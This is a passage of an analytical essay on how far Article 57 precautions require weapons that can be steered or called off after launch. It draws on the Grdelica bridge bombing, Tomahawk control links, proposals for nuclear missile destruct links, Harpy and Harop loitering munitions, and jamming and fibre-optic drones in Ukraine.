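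Article 57(2)(b) also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack already under way if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. A civilian's arrival therefore does not automatically require them to stop. Somebody has to weigh the likely harm against the value of the target, which at Grdelica meant weighing a trainload of passengers against one bridge on a supply route.

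The protocol does not define "feasible". A 1980 treaty on incendiary weapons defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. The committee called the duty to verify a target "high but not absolute" and left commanders and aircrew some discretion over how to use their resources. In a passage on environmental damage, it said a commander should choose the weapon most likely to limit incidental harm, but may consider his stocks, future needs, the timing of the attack and the risk to his own forces.

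Article 57(2)(b) does not specify who must cancel an attack, so it can be read in two ways. On a narrow reading, it binds only people who can stop the weapon. A crew that has fired a missile with no control link cannot cancel the attack, so its legal duties of care all apply before launch. On a wide reading, an army cannot escape the duty by choosing weapons that make it impossible to carry out. The ability to call off an attack then counts as one of the precautions in choosing a weapon, and a commander who has a weapon that can be stopped after launch needs a reason to use one that cannot.

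The narrow reading fits the wording of 57(2)(b) better, since a law can hardly order people to do what they cannot. But the wide reading can rest on 57(2)(a), which requires feasible precautions in the choice of weapons. Under the wide reading, commanders should prefer steerable weapons where civilians may turn up, but could still choose another kind for a good military reason. In 2026, governments were still arguing over reassessment after launch.

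On either reading, NATO's choice of weapon at Grdelica was defensible. The crew could steer the bomb, so any breach must have been in the planning or in how they used it.

### What the committee decided about each bomb

The committee was looking for crimes, a narrower category than breaches of Article 57. An unlawful attack could be a crime before the tribunal only if the attacker acted intentionally or recklessly, not merely negligently.

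Wenz believed that the crew had deliberately aimed the first bomb at the train. The committee studied the frames in his report and disagreed. The crosshairs stayed on the bridge throughout, and the train became visible only while the bomb was in flight. A few seconds before impact, the aim point dropped by a couple of feet, which the committee took as a sign that the operator was still aiming at the span. The movement may also mean that the operator could still adjust the aim at that point, although the bomb's own tracking could have caused it.

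Wenz also argued that a weapons officer, not the pilot, had steered the bomb. The committee thought this irrelevant because either man would have been busy with several tasks, including keeping the aircraft flying and safe from attack. This is the weakest step in its reasoning, because an F-15E has a second crew member so that the person guiding the weapon does not also have to fly. The committee concluded that the operator had failed to recognise the train in the very short time available, and that the evidence on the first bomb did not justify an investigation.

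The committee's members could not agree whether the operator had shown an element of recklessness in the second bombing. The report does not give either side's arguments, but they are not hard to guess. The crew knew that a train was on a short bridge, had time to think while they circled, and attacked into smoke that hid the train's position. In their favour, they aimed at the far end of the bridge and may not have realised that the train had moved. They may also have been following instructions. In The Independent's *Pilot bombed train twice, says Nato*, a senior air commander indicates that the crew's orders would have called for two attacks on the bridge.

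Despite the split, all the committee's members agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate the crew, and they found nothing to justify investigating the crew's superiors. This is a little surprising, because to open an investigation the law required only credible evidence tending to show that crimes may have been committed. The prosecutor could demand more, though. The committee's general explanation was that either the law was too unclear or an investigation was unlikely to produce enough evidence for charges.

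The committee worked entirely from documents, tended to assume that NATO's press statements were honest, and spoke to nobody who had directed or flown the missions. When the prosecutor's office asked NATO about particular incidents, NATO replied in general terms, according to the ICTY. The crew could have explained what they saw on the screen and what their orders were. Because the committee did not hear from them, the decision not to investigate is weak evidence of whether they behaved properly.

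### Amnesty's criticism and the replies

Amnesty International published its own findings a few days before the committee did. It criticised the first attack because the aircraft, or another one, could have flown over the area beforehand to check for trains, and then waited. It was much more critical of the second because, whatever the smoke concealed, the pilot knew that the train was on the bridge. Amnesty concluded that going ahead appeared to violate Article 57. In its view, only a bridge of exceptional military importance at that moment could have justified the likely deaths, and NATO had never argued that this one was.

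The complaint about the first bomb is arguable. An extra pass might have revealed the train, but it would have exposed an aircraft to Yugoslav air defences, and that risk can count for something in judging what was "feasible". The complaint about the second bomb is stronger, because the crew knew about the train without needing a better sensor or faster link.

NATO (2000) dismissed the allegations as "baseless and ill-founded". Its spokesman Mark Laity told Krushelnycky (2000), in *Did NATO Commit War Crimes?*, that fewer than 100 of some 10,000 bombing missions had caused unintended civilian deaths or injuries. That is a reasonable defence of the care taken across the campaign, but it doesn't explain why the crew dropped a second bomb on this bridge. In February 2000, NATO officials in Brussels told Amnesty's delegates that they were not aware of the second bomb, which Clark had described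 to the press ten months earlier. One official supposed that an internal investigation must have cleared the pilot.

In IWPR's *'NATO Case'* (2000), a bulletin on the court's work, Del Ponte gives three reasons for reaching a different conclusion from Amnesty's: her office's greater expertise, the possibility that Amnesty lacked some of her office's information, and her obligation to collect evidence that could prove a case in court beyond reasonable doubt. The point about information is unconvincing, since the committee admitted that most of its material was public. The point about proof is a good one, because Amnesty could be right that the crew broke the rule while Del Ponte was right that she could not convict anyone of a crime. Human Rights Watch's *Civilian Deaths in the NATO Air Campaign* draws the same distinction for the bombing as a whole, finding violations of international humanitarian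 law but no evidence of war crimes.

### Steering into empty ground

Crews sometimes divert a weapon in its last seconds to spare civilians, which is the purpose of Article 57(2)(b). A laser-guided missile flies towards a laser spot on the target, often projected from the launching aircraft. If a civilian approaches, the operator can move the spot to bare ground nearby, and the missile follows it. Switching the laser off would be riskier, because the missile would lose its guidance and could land somewhere unintended. The missile can turn only so far in the time left, so a careful crew picks the empty ground before firing.

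Other kinds of guidance allow the same manoeuvre as long as a person is still steering. During the Gaza war of December 2008 and January 2009, the Israeli military released video of an operator turning a missile away from its target in mid-flight because civilians had come too close. Armies choose which videos to publish, so the footage shows that a crew can do this but not how often crews do. A wide view of the surroundings, which a drone circling overhead can provide, also helps. The Grdelica operator was looking at a small screen with the bridge in the middle.

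In *Grdelica train bombing*, a training exercise on the law of war, Giugni (2024) asks Australian students what could have prevented the deaths. NATO adopted one answer later in the campaign, after it bombed a bridge in the town of Varvarin in the middle of the day on 30 May 1999 and killed 11 civilians. Lieutenant General Michael Short, who commanded the air war, then had pilots directed not to attack bridges in daylight, at weekends, on market days or on holidays. Human Rights Watch found no evidence that daylight had been critical to destroying the Varvarin bridge.

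Limits of this kind do not depend on a control link or on someone noticing a train within seven seconds. The daylight rule would have prohibited the attack at Grdelica, which took place at 11:40 a.m. But trains run at night too, so the planners would still have needed a timetable.

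## Tomahawk, ballistic missiles and Harpy: the case for weapons that cannot be called back

The crew at Grdelica could steer their bomb until moments before it hit. When a weapon cannot be controlled after launch, people must make all their decisions beforehand. Soldiers have used such weapons since they first threw spears, and there is a serious case for them, though it is much stronger for some than for others. The Tomahawk cruise missile received a control link in 2004, nuclear ballistic missiles have never carried a destruct command in service, and the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, searches for its own targets.

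### The defence

The main argument for these weapons is that a person has already exercised control by choosing the target. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, compares an expert archer, who reads the wind and waits for a lull before shooting, with a novice who shoots rashly. Neither can touch the arrow afterwards, but only the expert controlled the shot. Devitt then imagines an arrow with stabilisers that push it back on course. No human controls it in flight, but it carries out what the archer intended, and Devitt puts the Tomahawk in the same category. If a civilian walks into the target after launch, people have traditionally thought the death terrible but not immoral, so long as whoever fired did the best they could with what they knew.

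*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) calls this control by design, which people exercise before an engagement, as opposed to the power to terminate one in progress. Lipton (2023), in *From Land Mines to Drones, Tech Has Driven Fears About Autonomous Arms*, quotes Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, who likens homing missiles to an attack dog that police send after a suspect. The dog finds its own way, but an officer picked the suspect. The comparison is slightly misleading for weapons that cannot be called back, because police dogs learn to let go when their handler calls.

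Three further claims support the main one. A missile that hits within a minute or two leaves little time for anything to change. An enemy can jam or seize a control link, and a transmission can reveal the sender's position, which matters most to a submarine. A link also costs money, adds weight and can break.

If someone chose the target well and the flight is short, a control link is of little use. But a link that the enemy can seize does harm, and an army would be better off without it even if it were free.

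Devitt concedes that control weakens as more time passes between the decision and its effect, and as more can go wrong in between. Devitt also considers a projectile that could abort by itself, without a link, if a child walked into the building. That would meet the objection about jamming only if the projectile could reliably recognise a child.

### Tomahawk: a missile that gained a link

The Tomahawk is in effect a small jet aircraft with a warhead. Ships and submarines launch it at targets on land. The US Navy first used it in combat in 1991 and has fired more than 2,300 since, according to *Tomahawk*, a page from NAVAIR, the Navy's aviation command. *Navy Accepts Tactical Tomahawk to Fleet* (Garamone, 2004) gives it a range of 1,000 miles (1,600 kilometres) and a speed of 550 miles per hour, so a full-range flight takes about an hour and fifty minutes.

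Early Tomahawks flew to the target that planners had loaded, and nobody could redirect them. Block IV, which entered the fleet in 2004, has a two-way satellite link. An operator can switch it to any of 15 alternative targets stored on board or send it to any GPS coordinates. It can circle over an area while it waits for orders, and its camera can send back pictures of the damage.

The Navy wanted the link because it made the missile more useful. Captain Robert Novak, the programme manager, said at the Pentagon ceremony in 2004 that it gave commanders "targeting flexibility". They could change a missile's target after launch, or keep it in the air until a more valuable target appeared. A later programme manager, Captain Joe Mauser, told Defense Update that in-flight updates extended the missile's reach to moving targets. Garamone's report of the ceremony does not mention sparing civilians.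 The link also lets an operator divert a missile away from a bus, but the Navy would have bought it without that benefit.

Neither flight time nor cost is a good reason to leave a control link off the Tomahawk. Its flight can last nearly two hours, long enough for a market to open or a convoy of refugees to stop for the night. Each Block IV, which could receive in-flight updates, was to cost about $729,000, against $1.4 million for the Block III it replaced. The Navy also redesigned the missile and placed a five-year order, so the lower price doesn't show that the link was free, but the link evidently did not make the missile unaffordable. The current Block V, which keeps in-flight updates, costs about $3.64 million.

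A control link need not reveal the launcher's position, because the new orders can come from somewhere other than the ship that fired. Defense Industry Daily's *Tomahawk's Chops* describes a missile that loiters while it waits for instructions from a fleet headquarters. A submarine can therefore fire and stay silent. The missile's own transmissions can still reveal it, which is a drawback for a weapon that flies low to avoid detection.

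If a jammer cuts the link, a Tomahawk presumably flies on to its stored target, as the older ones always did, so the Navy loses little beyond the benefit of the link. A takeover of the link would be far worse, because an intruder could send the missile new coordinates just as an operator does. The Navy took this threat seriously enough to test the missile's shipboard control system against cyber attacks, according to Defense Update.

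### A school in Minab

The claim that a person chose the target should be tested against a harder case than a market or a bus. On 28 February 2026, two Tomahawks hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports what officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the press about the strike.

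The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. By 2017 builders had walled it off from the base and given it separate entrances, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and painted play markings. One intelligence analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database used for targeting, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

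Staff at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, put the site into Maven, a targeting system that uses AI to combine data from many sources. Some of them expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir, which makes Maven, said that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The command's civilian-protection team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

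People therefore did choose this target, through a long chain of analysts, lawyers and commanders, as the defence claimed, but this did little to support the defence because nobody in the chain knew what they were choosing. United Nations investigators said in September 2026 that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence" and that there were reasonable grounds to call the attack a war crime. The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility by then.

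Minab also exposes a weakness in the claim about short flights. The time that matters runs from the last proper look at the target until the missile hits, and the flight is only the end of it. At Minab, the important change had happened about nine years before launch, so a missile that arrived in ninety seconds would have killed the same children.

A control link could have helped only if somebody had used it to take another look at the target, seen a school, and had the authority to stop. That would be hard for an operator on a day with a thousand targets. A new satellite picture and an analyst with time to study it would have been a better safeguard. Faster planning may make such a check less likely. Defense Industry Daily reports that the generation of Tomahawk with the link cut mission planning from 80 hours of work to one. Most of the 80 hours presumably went into the route, but somebody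 might also have asked about the building in that time.

### The destruct button on test missiles

When the United States tests a ballistic missile, a range safety officer can blow it up by remote control if it strays. *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (Frankel, 1990) mentions a test of a Trident II submarine missile in which the officer came within seconds of doing so. Missiles deployed with real warheads cannot be destroyed this way. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) confirms that this is still true of American land-based, submarine and cruise missiles.

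Strategic Air Command, which controlled the Air Force's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles during the Cold War, refused to fit the device because it feared that the Soviet Union might find a way to trigger it on every missile in flight. Allen and Levin take this from Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*, which quotes General Thomas Power, an early head of the command. Power warned that if such a device existed at all, enemy agents who learned how it worked could use it to "dud" the missiles.

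The claim that a person chose the target is weakest here, because the danger is a launch that no authorised person chose, which could result from an accident, a mutinous crew or a false alarm. Accidental launches do happen with conventional missiles, as when an Indian BrahMos landed in Pakistan in 2022. The 1971 Accidents Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union obliges a country that has such an accident to make every effort at once to render the weapon harmless or destroy it. Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out that nobody, including the agreement's American negotiators, had given the United States the means to do this to a missile in flight. He searched military and contractors' archives and asked former officials, and found no government study of the idea.

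### Frankel's proposal and the stolen code

He proposed a "destructive action link", named after the permissive action link, an electronic lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until somebody enters a code. It would work in five steps:

1. Sensors at the missile field, or satellites that see the heat of a rocket's exhaust, detect the launch.
2. They pass the information to a control centre.
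3. The people with authority to order a launch decide whether this one was legitimate.
4. If it was not, the centre transmits a destruct code, normally by satellite.
5. The centre tells the target country what happened, with the missile's position and course, so that its radars can follow the destruction.

The radio link looked easy to engineer. Frankel calculated that a satellite 36,000 kilometres up would need a transmitter of no more than 12 watts, about the power of an LED bulb, to reach a receiver on the warhead. Destroying the warhead in a way that would convince the target country was harder. Disarming it would be cheapest, but the target country would still see it coming and might retaliate. If an ordinary explosion destroyed it, that country might suspect a trick. Frankel therefore considered setting off the warhead high in space at a very low yield, since satellites could detect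 the X-rays and confirm that it was gone.

A cruise missile could instead turn towards an ocean and climb until radars could see it. Infrared satellites would miss its launch, so Frankel wanted the missile to carry a small transmitter to announce the launch. Cruise missiles take hours to arrive, so the announcement could wait until it no longer gave away the launch position. This delay works well for a long flight, but a short flight leaves no time for it.

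Frankel took seriously the risk that an enemy might guess, intercept or steal the code. He made guessing impractical by using a random string of 32 ones and zeros, which has about four billion possible values, and having the missile accept only a few attempts. Even 100 guesses would have only about a 1 in 43 million chance of success. When the missile's owners changed the code, they could encrypt the new one with a random key of the same length and use that key only once, so an eavesdropper would learn nothing about the code. Frankel would protect the codes from spies by spreading them over several sites, or by splitting each code so that a thief needed pieces from more than one place.

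He admitted that no arrangement could eliminate the risk of espionage. He quoted McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, as telling him that "the President would want to be told that there is no risk." So he added a "disable code". Once a president had irrevocably ordered an attack, the control centre would send the missile this code to switch off the destruct device permanently, so that a stolen destruct code would be useless.

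This ingenious reply seems to me complete for a deliberate attack, except that the missile becomes a one-way weapon again, so a president who changed his mind could not stop it. The reply is less complete for launch on warning, in which a country fires its missiles because its sensors report an incoming attack. Frankel would then hold back the disable code to give leaders about 20 more minutes to find out whether the warning was false. But if the warning is true, the destruct device stays active just when an enemy with stolen codes would most want to use it. General Power's objection therefore still applies during those 20 minutes, though much less strongly.

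Those extra minutes also raise the worry that leaders might fire missiles more readily if they thought they could call them back. Frankel mentions the possibility of a president using the device to "play chicken" and replies that little in forty years of nuclear history suggests this. The reply is weak, because the leaders in that period all knew that they could not call a missile back.

The remaining objections were cost and complexity. The satellites and modified warheads would be the main expense, and Frankel accepted that putting permissive action links on naval weapons, which still lacked them in 1990, would be much cheaper. Retired submarine commanders told him they also disliked destruct devices, mainly because extra parts might make the missiles less reliable. When he made them choose, they somewhat preferred the destruct device to a permissive action link because it would not stop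 a captain from firing.

### Later attempts, and the bomber

The idea of fitting nuclear missiles with self-destruct devices has come back at least twice. In 2001 the former senator Sam Nunn proposed that the United States, Russia and others do this. According to *Strategic Weapons* (Cole, 2001), Nunn expected the devices to protect countries against accidental or unauthorised launches more cheaply and effectively than a missile defence system.

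Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Levin, who runs a technology company, want an abort link in Sentinel, the missile due to replace the Minuteman III. Their main argument is that engineers can now secure a radio channel far better than Power's generation could. A missile takes about 30 minutes to reach Russia from the continental United States, and about half as long from a submarine. Allen and Levin say controllers could contact the missile during its five-minute climb and its long coast through space. In roughly the last minute, hot gas around the re-entering warhead blocks radio until just before the explosion.

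That is probably right, but Frankel had largely solved this part of the problem. His destruct code was a matching random number, so there was no cipher to break, and the remaining risk was a spy. Allen and Levin's suggestion that crews load new codes immediately before launch is more useful, because it leaves a spy little time to steal them.

They also cite the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as rocket flares. His case supports them only in part, because he prevented a war by using his judgement before launch, which required no link to a missile. If he had passed on the warning and his superiors had fired, they would have learned of the mistake within minutes but would have had no way to stop their missiles.

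American policy focuses on safeguards before launch. War on the Rocks describes permissive action links as one of the first barriers. The Arms Control Association describes Air Force teams that look for ways to cause an unauthorised launch, and software rules that make it far easier to block a launch than to start one. These safeguards reduce the need for a destruct command, but they cannot help after a launch that gets past them or one that a president orders because of a false alarm.

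Bombers are the exception in the nuclear arsenal because they can be called back. According to NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear risk, Strategic Air Command kept some of them constantly in the air for part of the Cold War, under programmes such as Chrome Dome. It could do this because a bomber's crew can turn round if ordered to. American crews were also instructed to turn back at a set point unless they received a valid order to continue.

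The bomber procedure works like approval of each attack, and Frankel's device works like a veto, so if a jammer silences the radio, the bomber goes home but the missile carries on. A missile that needed a second order in flight would be safer against accidents, but an enemy could defeat it with a jammer, without stealing a code. The bomber also loses its advantage once its crew releases a nuclear bomb or cruise missile, because nobody can call the weapon back.

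### Harpy: a weapon that searches

A Tomahawk or ballistic missile crew knows what its weapon is meant to hit, but a Harpy crew may not. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed the Harpy in the 1980s and 1990s to destroy air-defence radars. IAI advertises it as "Fully Autonomous" and says that users can launch it without knowing where the target is.

*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) describes how the Harpy works. Before launch, the crew sets an area and the radio frequencies of the radars they want to destroy. The Harpy flies to the area and circles, for up to nine hours in all, while it listens for a matching signal. When it detects one, it homes in on the source and explodes. If the radar goes silent, the weapon can break off the attack and return to circling. The enemy's radar operator can therefore stop an attack that the Harpy's own crew may be unable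 to stop. IAI later developed a data link for the weapon. Bode and Watts caution that outsiders cannot verify when armies use the Harpy in its autonomous mode.

Devitt groups loitering munitions with the Tomahawk as weapons that persist towards a human-selected target. That description does not fit the Harpy, because its crew selects a kind of object and a place to look, and the weapon's software chooses the particular radar. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* reports that Scharre's *Army of None* makes the same distinction between homing missiles and loitering munitions that search for targets and decide to attack them on their own.

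The difference matters because the harm of an attack depends on what is near the target. A commander can find out whether a known radar stands beside a clinic before ordering a strike on it, but can't do so when launching a Harpy, because the radar it attacks may be on a truck that has not parked yet. The commander therefore cannot weigh the expected civilian harm against the value of that radar. If nobody is watching, nobody can cancel the attack when a clinic comes into view, though Article 57(2)(b) would require a person who could cancel it to do so.

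The size of the search area makes the problem worse. A circle with a radius of ten kilometres, for example, is about 31,000 times as large as a one-hectare farmyard, and a good deal will change inside it over nine hours. Bode and Watts quote Article 36, a British campaign group, which argues that a larger area and a longer flight both reduce predictability and so reduce human control.

CEPA's *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI* offers the best defence of the Harpy. It argues that the weapon's behaviour is predictable, though it may still harm civilians, because it cannot learn or alter its mission and attacks only within the area and frequency range that a person set. But a person can know the rule a weapon follows without knowing whom it will harm, as with a landmine. A stronger point in the Harpy's favour is that it searches for air-defence radars, which are military equipment with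 distinctive signals, so it will probably hit the right kind of object. The same design would be far more dangerous if it searched for trucks, which civilians also use.

Weapons launched at a target that a person selected can also end up searching for targets themselves. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is doubtful that the commander selected those targets, and unclear who would be accountable for an unlawful attack on one.

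Few armies had built weapons like the Harpy by 2014. In a post for CNAS (2014), a Washington think tank, Scharre called it the only wide-area weapon of its kind in use, and found this curious given how much people expected of autonomous weapons. Part of his explanation, which Just Security also published, was practical. The US Navy had designed a search-and-destroy missile to attack Soviet ships beyond the horizon, but its officers had no good way of knowing where to send it. If they had known, they could have used an ordinary homing missile. An American loitering weapon of the 1990s never entered service, and the version in development when Scharre wrote had a human in the loop.

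### Harop: the same maker adds an operator

IAI began work on the Harop, the Harpy's successor, in the late 1990s. It replaced the radar-seeking sensor with a camera and put a person in charge of the attack. In Vayu Aerospace's *IAI's family of loitering attack systems*, an IAI source said the operator's role was "greatly avoiding collateral damage". IAI was praising its own product, but it also makes the leading autonomous weapon and was conceding that a person improves it.

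Bode and Watts identify four points at which the operator can control the Harop. The operator sets the area where it will circle, can move it elsewhere during the flight, inspects the target on video before authorising an attack, and can abort the dive if something changes. The weapon can then climb away and try again. FlightGlobal's *IAI's Harop ups the stakes on SEAD* reports that a satellite link lets the operator select targets throughout the flight, and IAI's *HAROP* (2025) lists the weapon's endurance as nine hours.

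The Harop's search is much less troubling because an operator sees the particular target and its surroundings before the attack. Unlike the Harpy, however, the Harop depends on its link. IAI advertises immunity to the jamming of satellite navigation, but that only helps the weapon determine its position and doesn't protect the video or the operator's commands from jamming.

Operators cost money too. The Polish manufacturer WB Group claims that one person can control ten of its Warmate loitering munitions at once. Bode and Watts warn that such arrangements can overload the operator, who may have only a moment to examine each target.

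IAI now also sells a smaller weapon with both kinds of sensor, and lists operation with a person in the loop or full autonomy "as an option". A buyer can therefore use an operator and switch to full autonomy when jamming makes control impossible. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes this use of autonomy as a fail-safe that lets a mission continue within limits people have already set. How reassuring that is depends on whether those limits specify one target or a large area.

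### What a link is worth: a worked example

A simple calculation, using only illustrative numbers, shows how the length of a flight and the risk of takeover work against each other.

Suppose that changes serious enough to make a careful person call off an attack occur at random, at a rate of 0.1 per hour. The chance of at least one during a flight of *t* hours is then 1 − e^(−0.1*t*). Suppose also that the link works 90 per cent of the time, that an operator with a working link notices the change half the time, and that the weapon can still turn away in 80 per cent of those cases. An operator then notices and acts on 36 per cent of changes in time (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8), so the share of attacks that a link averts is 0.36 × (1 − e^(−0.1*t*)).

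But an enemy could take over the weapon through the link. The last two columns subtract a takeover chance of 1 or 5 per cent per flight, assuming each takeover is as bad as one attack that somebody should have stopped.

| Flight time | Chance of a relevant change | Attacks averted by a link | Net gain if the enemy takes over 1% of flights | Net gain if the enemy takes over 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
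| 90 seconds | 0.25% | 0.09% | −0.9 points | −4.9 points |
| 1 hour | 9.5% | 3.4% | +2.4 points | −1.6 points |
| 2 hours | 18.1% | 6.5% | +5.5 points | +1.5 points |
| 9 hours | 59.3% | 21.4% | +20.4 points | +16.4 points |

For the 90-second flight, a link would prevent about one wrong attack in 1,100, and even a small risk of takeover outweighs that. If the takeover risk is 1 per cent, the link does more good than harm on flights longer than about 17 minutes. If the risk is 5 per cent, the flight has to last longer than about an hour and a half, and a Tomahawk at full range would fly for slightly longer than that. The nine-hour row, which matches the Harop's endurance, understates the value of a link for a weapon that searches, because nobody has checked its target before launch.

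The results depend heavily on the rate of change, which varies by place. A rate of 0.1 per hour might well be reasonable for a village at midday. For a radar on an empty mountain, 0.01 might be reasonable, and the 17 minutes would become nearly three hours. An operator watching ten weapons at once will notice far fewer than half the changes.

The table assumes that the chance of takeover is the same for a short flight and a long one. That is reasonable for a stolen code, which works at once, but an enemy who must first break into the link has more time to do so on a longer flight. If the risk instead grows steadily with time, the length of the flight has much less effect on whether the link is worth having. For flights of up to two hours, the link is then worth having if the risk is below roughly 3 per cent per hour.

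The harm an intruder could do with the link matters just as much. If a takeover were ten times as bad as an ordinary wrong attack, because the intruder could send the missile into a city, a link on a one-hour flight would do more harm than good once the takeover risk passed 0.34 per cent. If the receiver accepts only an abort command, the intruder can waste a missile but cannot aim it at anyone. An abort-only receiver is therefore safer than one that accepts new coordinates, the capability the Navy paid for in the Block IV.

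The average loss also doesn't show the risk that worried General Power, which was losing the whole force at once. Suppose 400 missiles each had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of takeover. The enemy would disable 0.4 of them on average, and the chance of losing five or more would be less than one in 10,000. If a single stolen code worked on all 400, the average loss would still be 0.4 missiles, but there would be a one-in-1,000 chance of losing all of them. Frankel wanted separate codes at separate sites so that one stolen code could not disable the whole force.

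## Drones in Ukraine: what jamming does to the operator's control

In Ukraine, the usual attack on a control link is jamming, which is cruder than the enemy takeover General Power feared for his missiles. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, both armies have lined the front with transmitters that make radio control fail, and have had to work out how much of that control they can do without.

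Much of this jamming targets first-person-view (FPV) drones. A former operator describes them in War on the Rocks as having four propellers and measuring 7 to 12 inches along each side, with a pilot who wears goggles showing the view from the drone's nose. Most FPVs fly into the target and detonate up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive. UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement*, which summarises a Financial Times report, gives planned FPV output of at least three million for Ukraine and 3.5 million for Russia.

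### Noise and false positions

A jammer fills a radio receiver's frequencies with noise until the receiver can't pick out the signal meant for it. *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (2026) describes a design for keeping drones out of forbidden areas that includes jamming them with a small programmable radio. The radio transmits random noise in a band 20 megahertz wide around 2.4 gigahertz, where the drone listens for commands.

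The effect of jamming depends on how strong the operator's and jammer's signals are when they reach the drone, and radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. Suppose an operator and a jammer have equally powerful transmitters, and the jammer is beside a target 10 kilometres from the operator. Halfway there, the drone receives both signals at the same strength. At 500 metres from the target, the jamming is 361 times as strong as the commands. A jammer with a hundredth of the operator's power would still match the commands about 900 metres from the target. Antennas and terrain change these figures, and some radios can recover a command from jamming stronger than the command itself, but the commands still weaken relative to the jamming as the drone approaches the target.

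The drone sends video the other way, to a receiver beside the operator, 10 kilometres from the jammer in this example. A jammer at the target therefore disrupts the commands long before it disrupts the video. The operator may see a civilian step into view and be unable to turn the drone away.

Terrain tends to interrupt the video first. A drone has to descend to hit a vehicle, which puts trees, buildings and folds in the ground between it and the operator. Video usually breaks up sooner than steering commands because it carries far more data and comes from a small battery-powered transmitter, so pilots often fly the last few hundred metres with a bad picture or none. At 100 kilometres an hour, 500 metres takes 18 seconds.

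Satellite navigation is easier to disturb than a control link because its signals come from some 20,000 kilometres away and arrive extremely faint. Jamming drowns them out with noise, while spoofing replaces them with slightly stronger imitations that make the receiver calculate a false position. If the forged signals place a drone 500 metres east of its true position, its autopilot steers west to correct the error, and the drone hits the ground 500 metres west of its target. An operator with video may notice that the landscape is wrong. Without video, nobody notices the error until the drone comes down, possibly in another country.

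According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026), small commercial drones that lose their satellite position hover, try to return home, or land. The return may fail because it depends on that position. Lost-link routines on larger aircraft also depend on it, so an enemy who jams both the control link and the navigation can cut off the operator and disable the fallback at the same time.

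### A cable that nobody can jam

One response to jamming is to replace the radio link with a glass fibre. Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* describes a cable thinner than fishing line that trails from the drone back to its operator. The operator gets a clear picture at over 30 kilometres, and one Ukrainian unit has a model that reaches about 40. Within the cable's length, the operator can pilot the drone continuously until impact.

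Russia first used these drones in large numbers in August 2024, after Ukrainian troops crossed into its Kursk region. Ukraine lost 25 per cent more vehicles than Russia there, an unusual ratio for this war, and withdrew in March 2025. The cable probably contributed a good deal, but Kursk was a favourable place to use it because Ukraine supplied its troops along a single road. The evidence for where Russia used the drones comes from strike videos that Russian war bloggers chose to publish.

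The cable has drawbacks. In 24 Канал's *Не на оптоволокні*, a drone officer in Ukraine's Azov brigade says Russian units near Dobropillia still seem to fly radio-controlled FPVs more often than cable-controlled ones, though he admits the cable drones are hard to count because soldiers mostly find them after shooting them down or by following the fibre. Cable drones fly lower and slower than radio drones and struggle to climb, and the cable can snap. Mobile gun teams destroy many of them before they arrive.

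Fibre has also become expensive. According to UA.News, the price of good fibre has risen from about $4 to nearly $30 a kilometre, and the cable for a 30-kilometre flight can cost almost $1,000. The Kyiv Independent reports that a 50-kilometre spool costs about $2,500, up from $300, and that Ukraine relies on cable far less than Russia does. UA.News also cites a Chinese bank's estimate that drone makers could need 146 million kilometres of fibre in 2026. That looks too high, because it comes to more than 22 kilometres for each of the 6.5 million FPVs that the two countries planned to build, including all those that fly by radio.

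A pilot's full control of a drone protects civilians only if the pilot wants to spare them. The Institute for the Study of War compiled Ukrainian official reports of Russian FPV strikes on civilian targets between August and December 2025. It calls the collection illustrative, so the reports can't be used to calculate a rate. But FPV pilots fly by live video, so at least some of them presumably saw whom they were about to hit.

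### Locking on before the link fails

Another response to jamming is to finish the attack without the link. The pilot flies the drone to the target by radio and marks the target on the screen. The onboard computer stores an image of the marked patch, finds the same patch in each new camera image and steers to keep it in the centre. This is a semi-autonomous weapon, because a person selected the target. The pilot can still abort if the link survives, but armies buy the device for cases where it doesn't, so in practice the pilot's control ends once the target is marked.

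Ukraine's TFL-1 module takes over from the operator for the last 400 to 500 metres, according to RBC-Ukraine, which cites the French newspaper Le Monde. In tests, its first ten launches all hit. That is encouraging, but a module that hits 75 per cent of the time would hit ten in a row about one time in eighteen, and hitting a target is easier in a test than in combat.

In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry ran a larger trial with Brave1, the government's defence technology programme. Under the rules given in *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, seven companies each had three attempts to fly a drone 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Two hits were enough to pass, and six companies passed. A drone that hits only half the time has an even chance of passing, so the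 trial was a weak test of accuracy. It also did not test whether the drones could stop if the vehicle turned out to be the wrong one.

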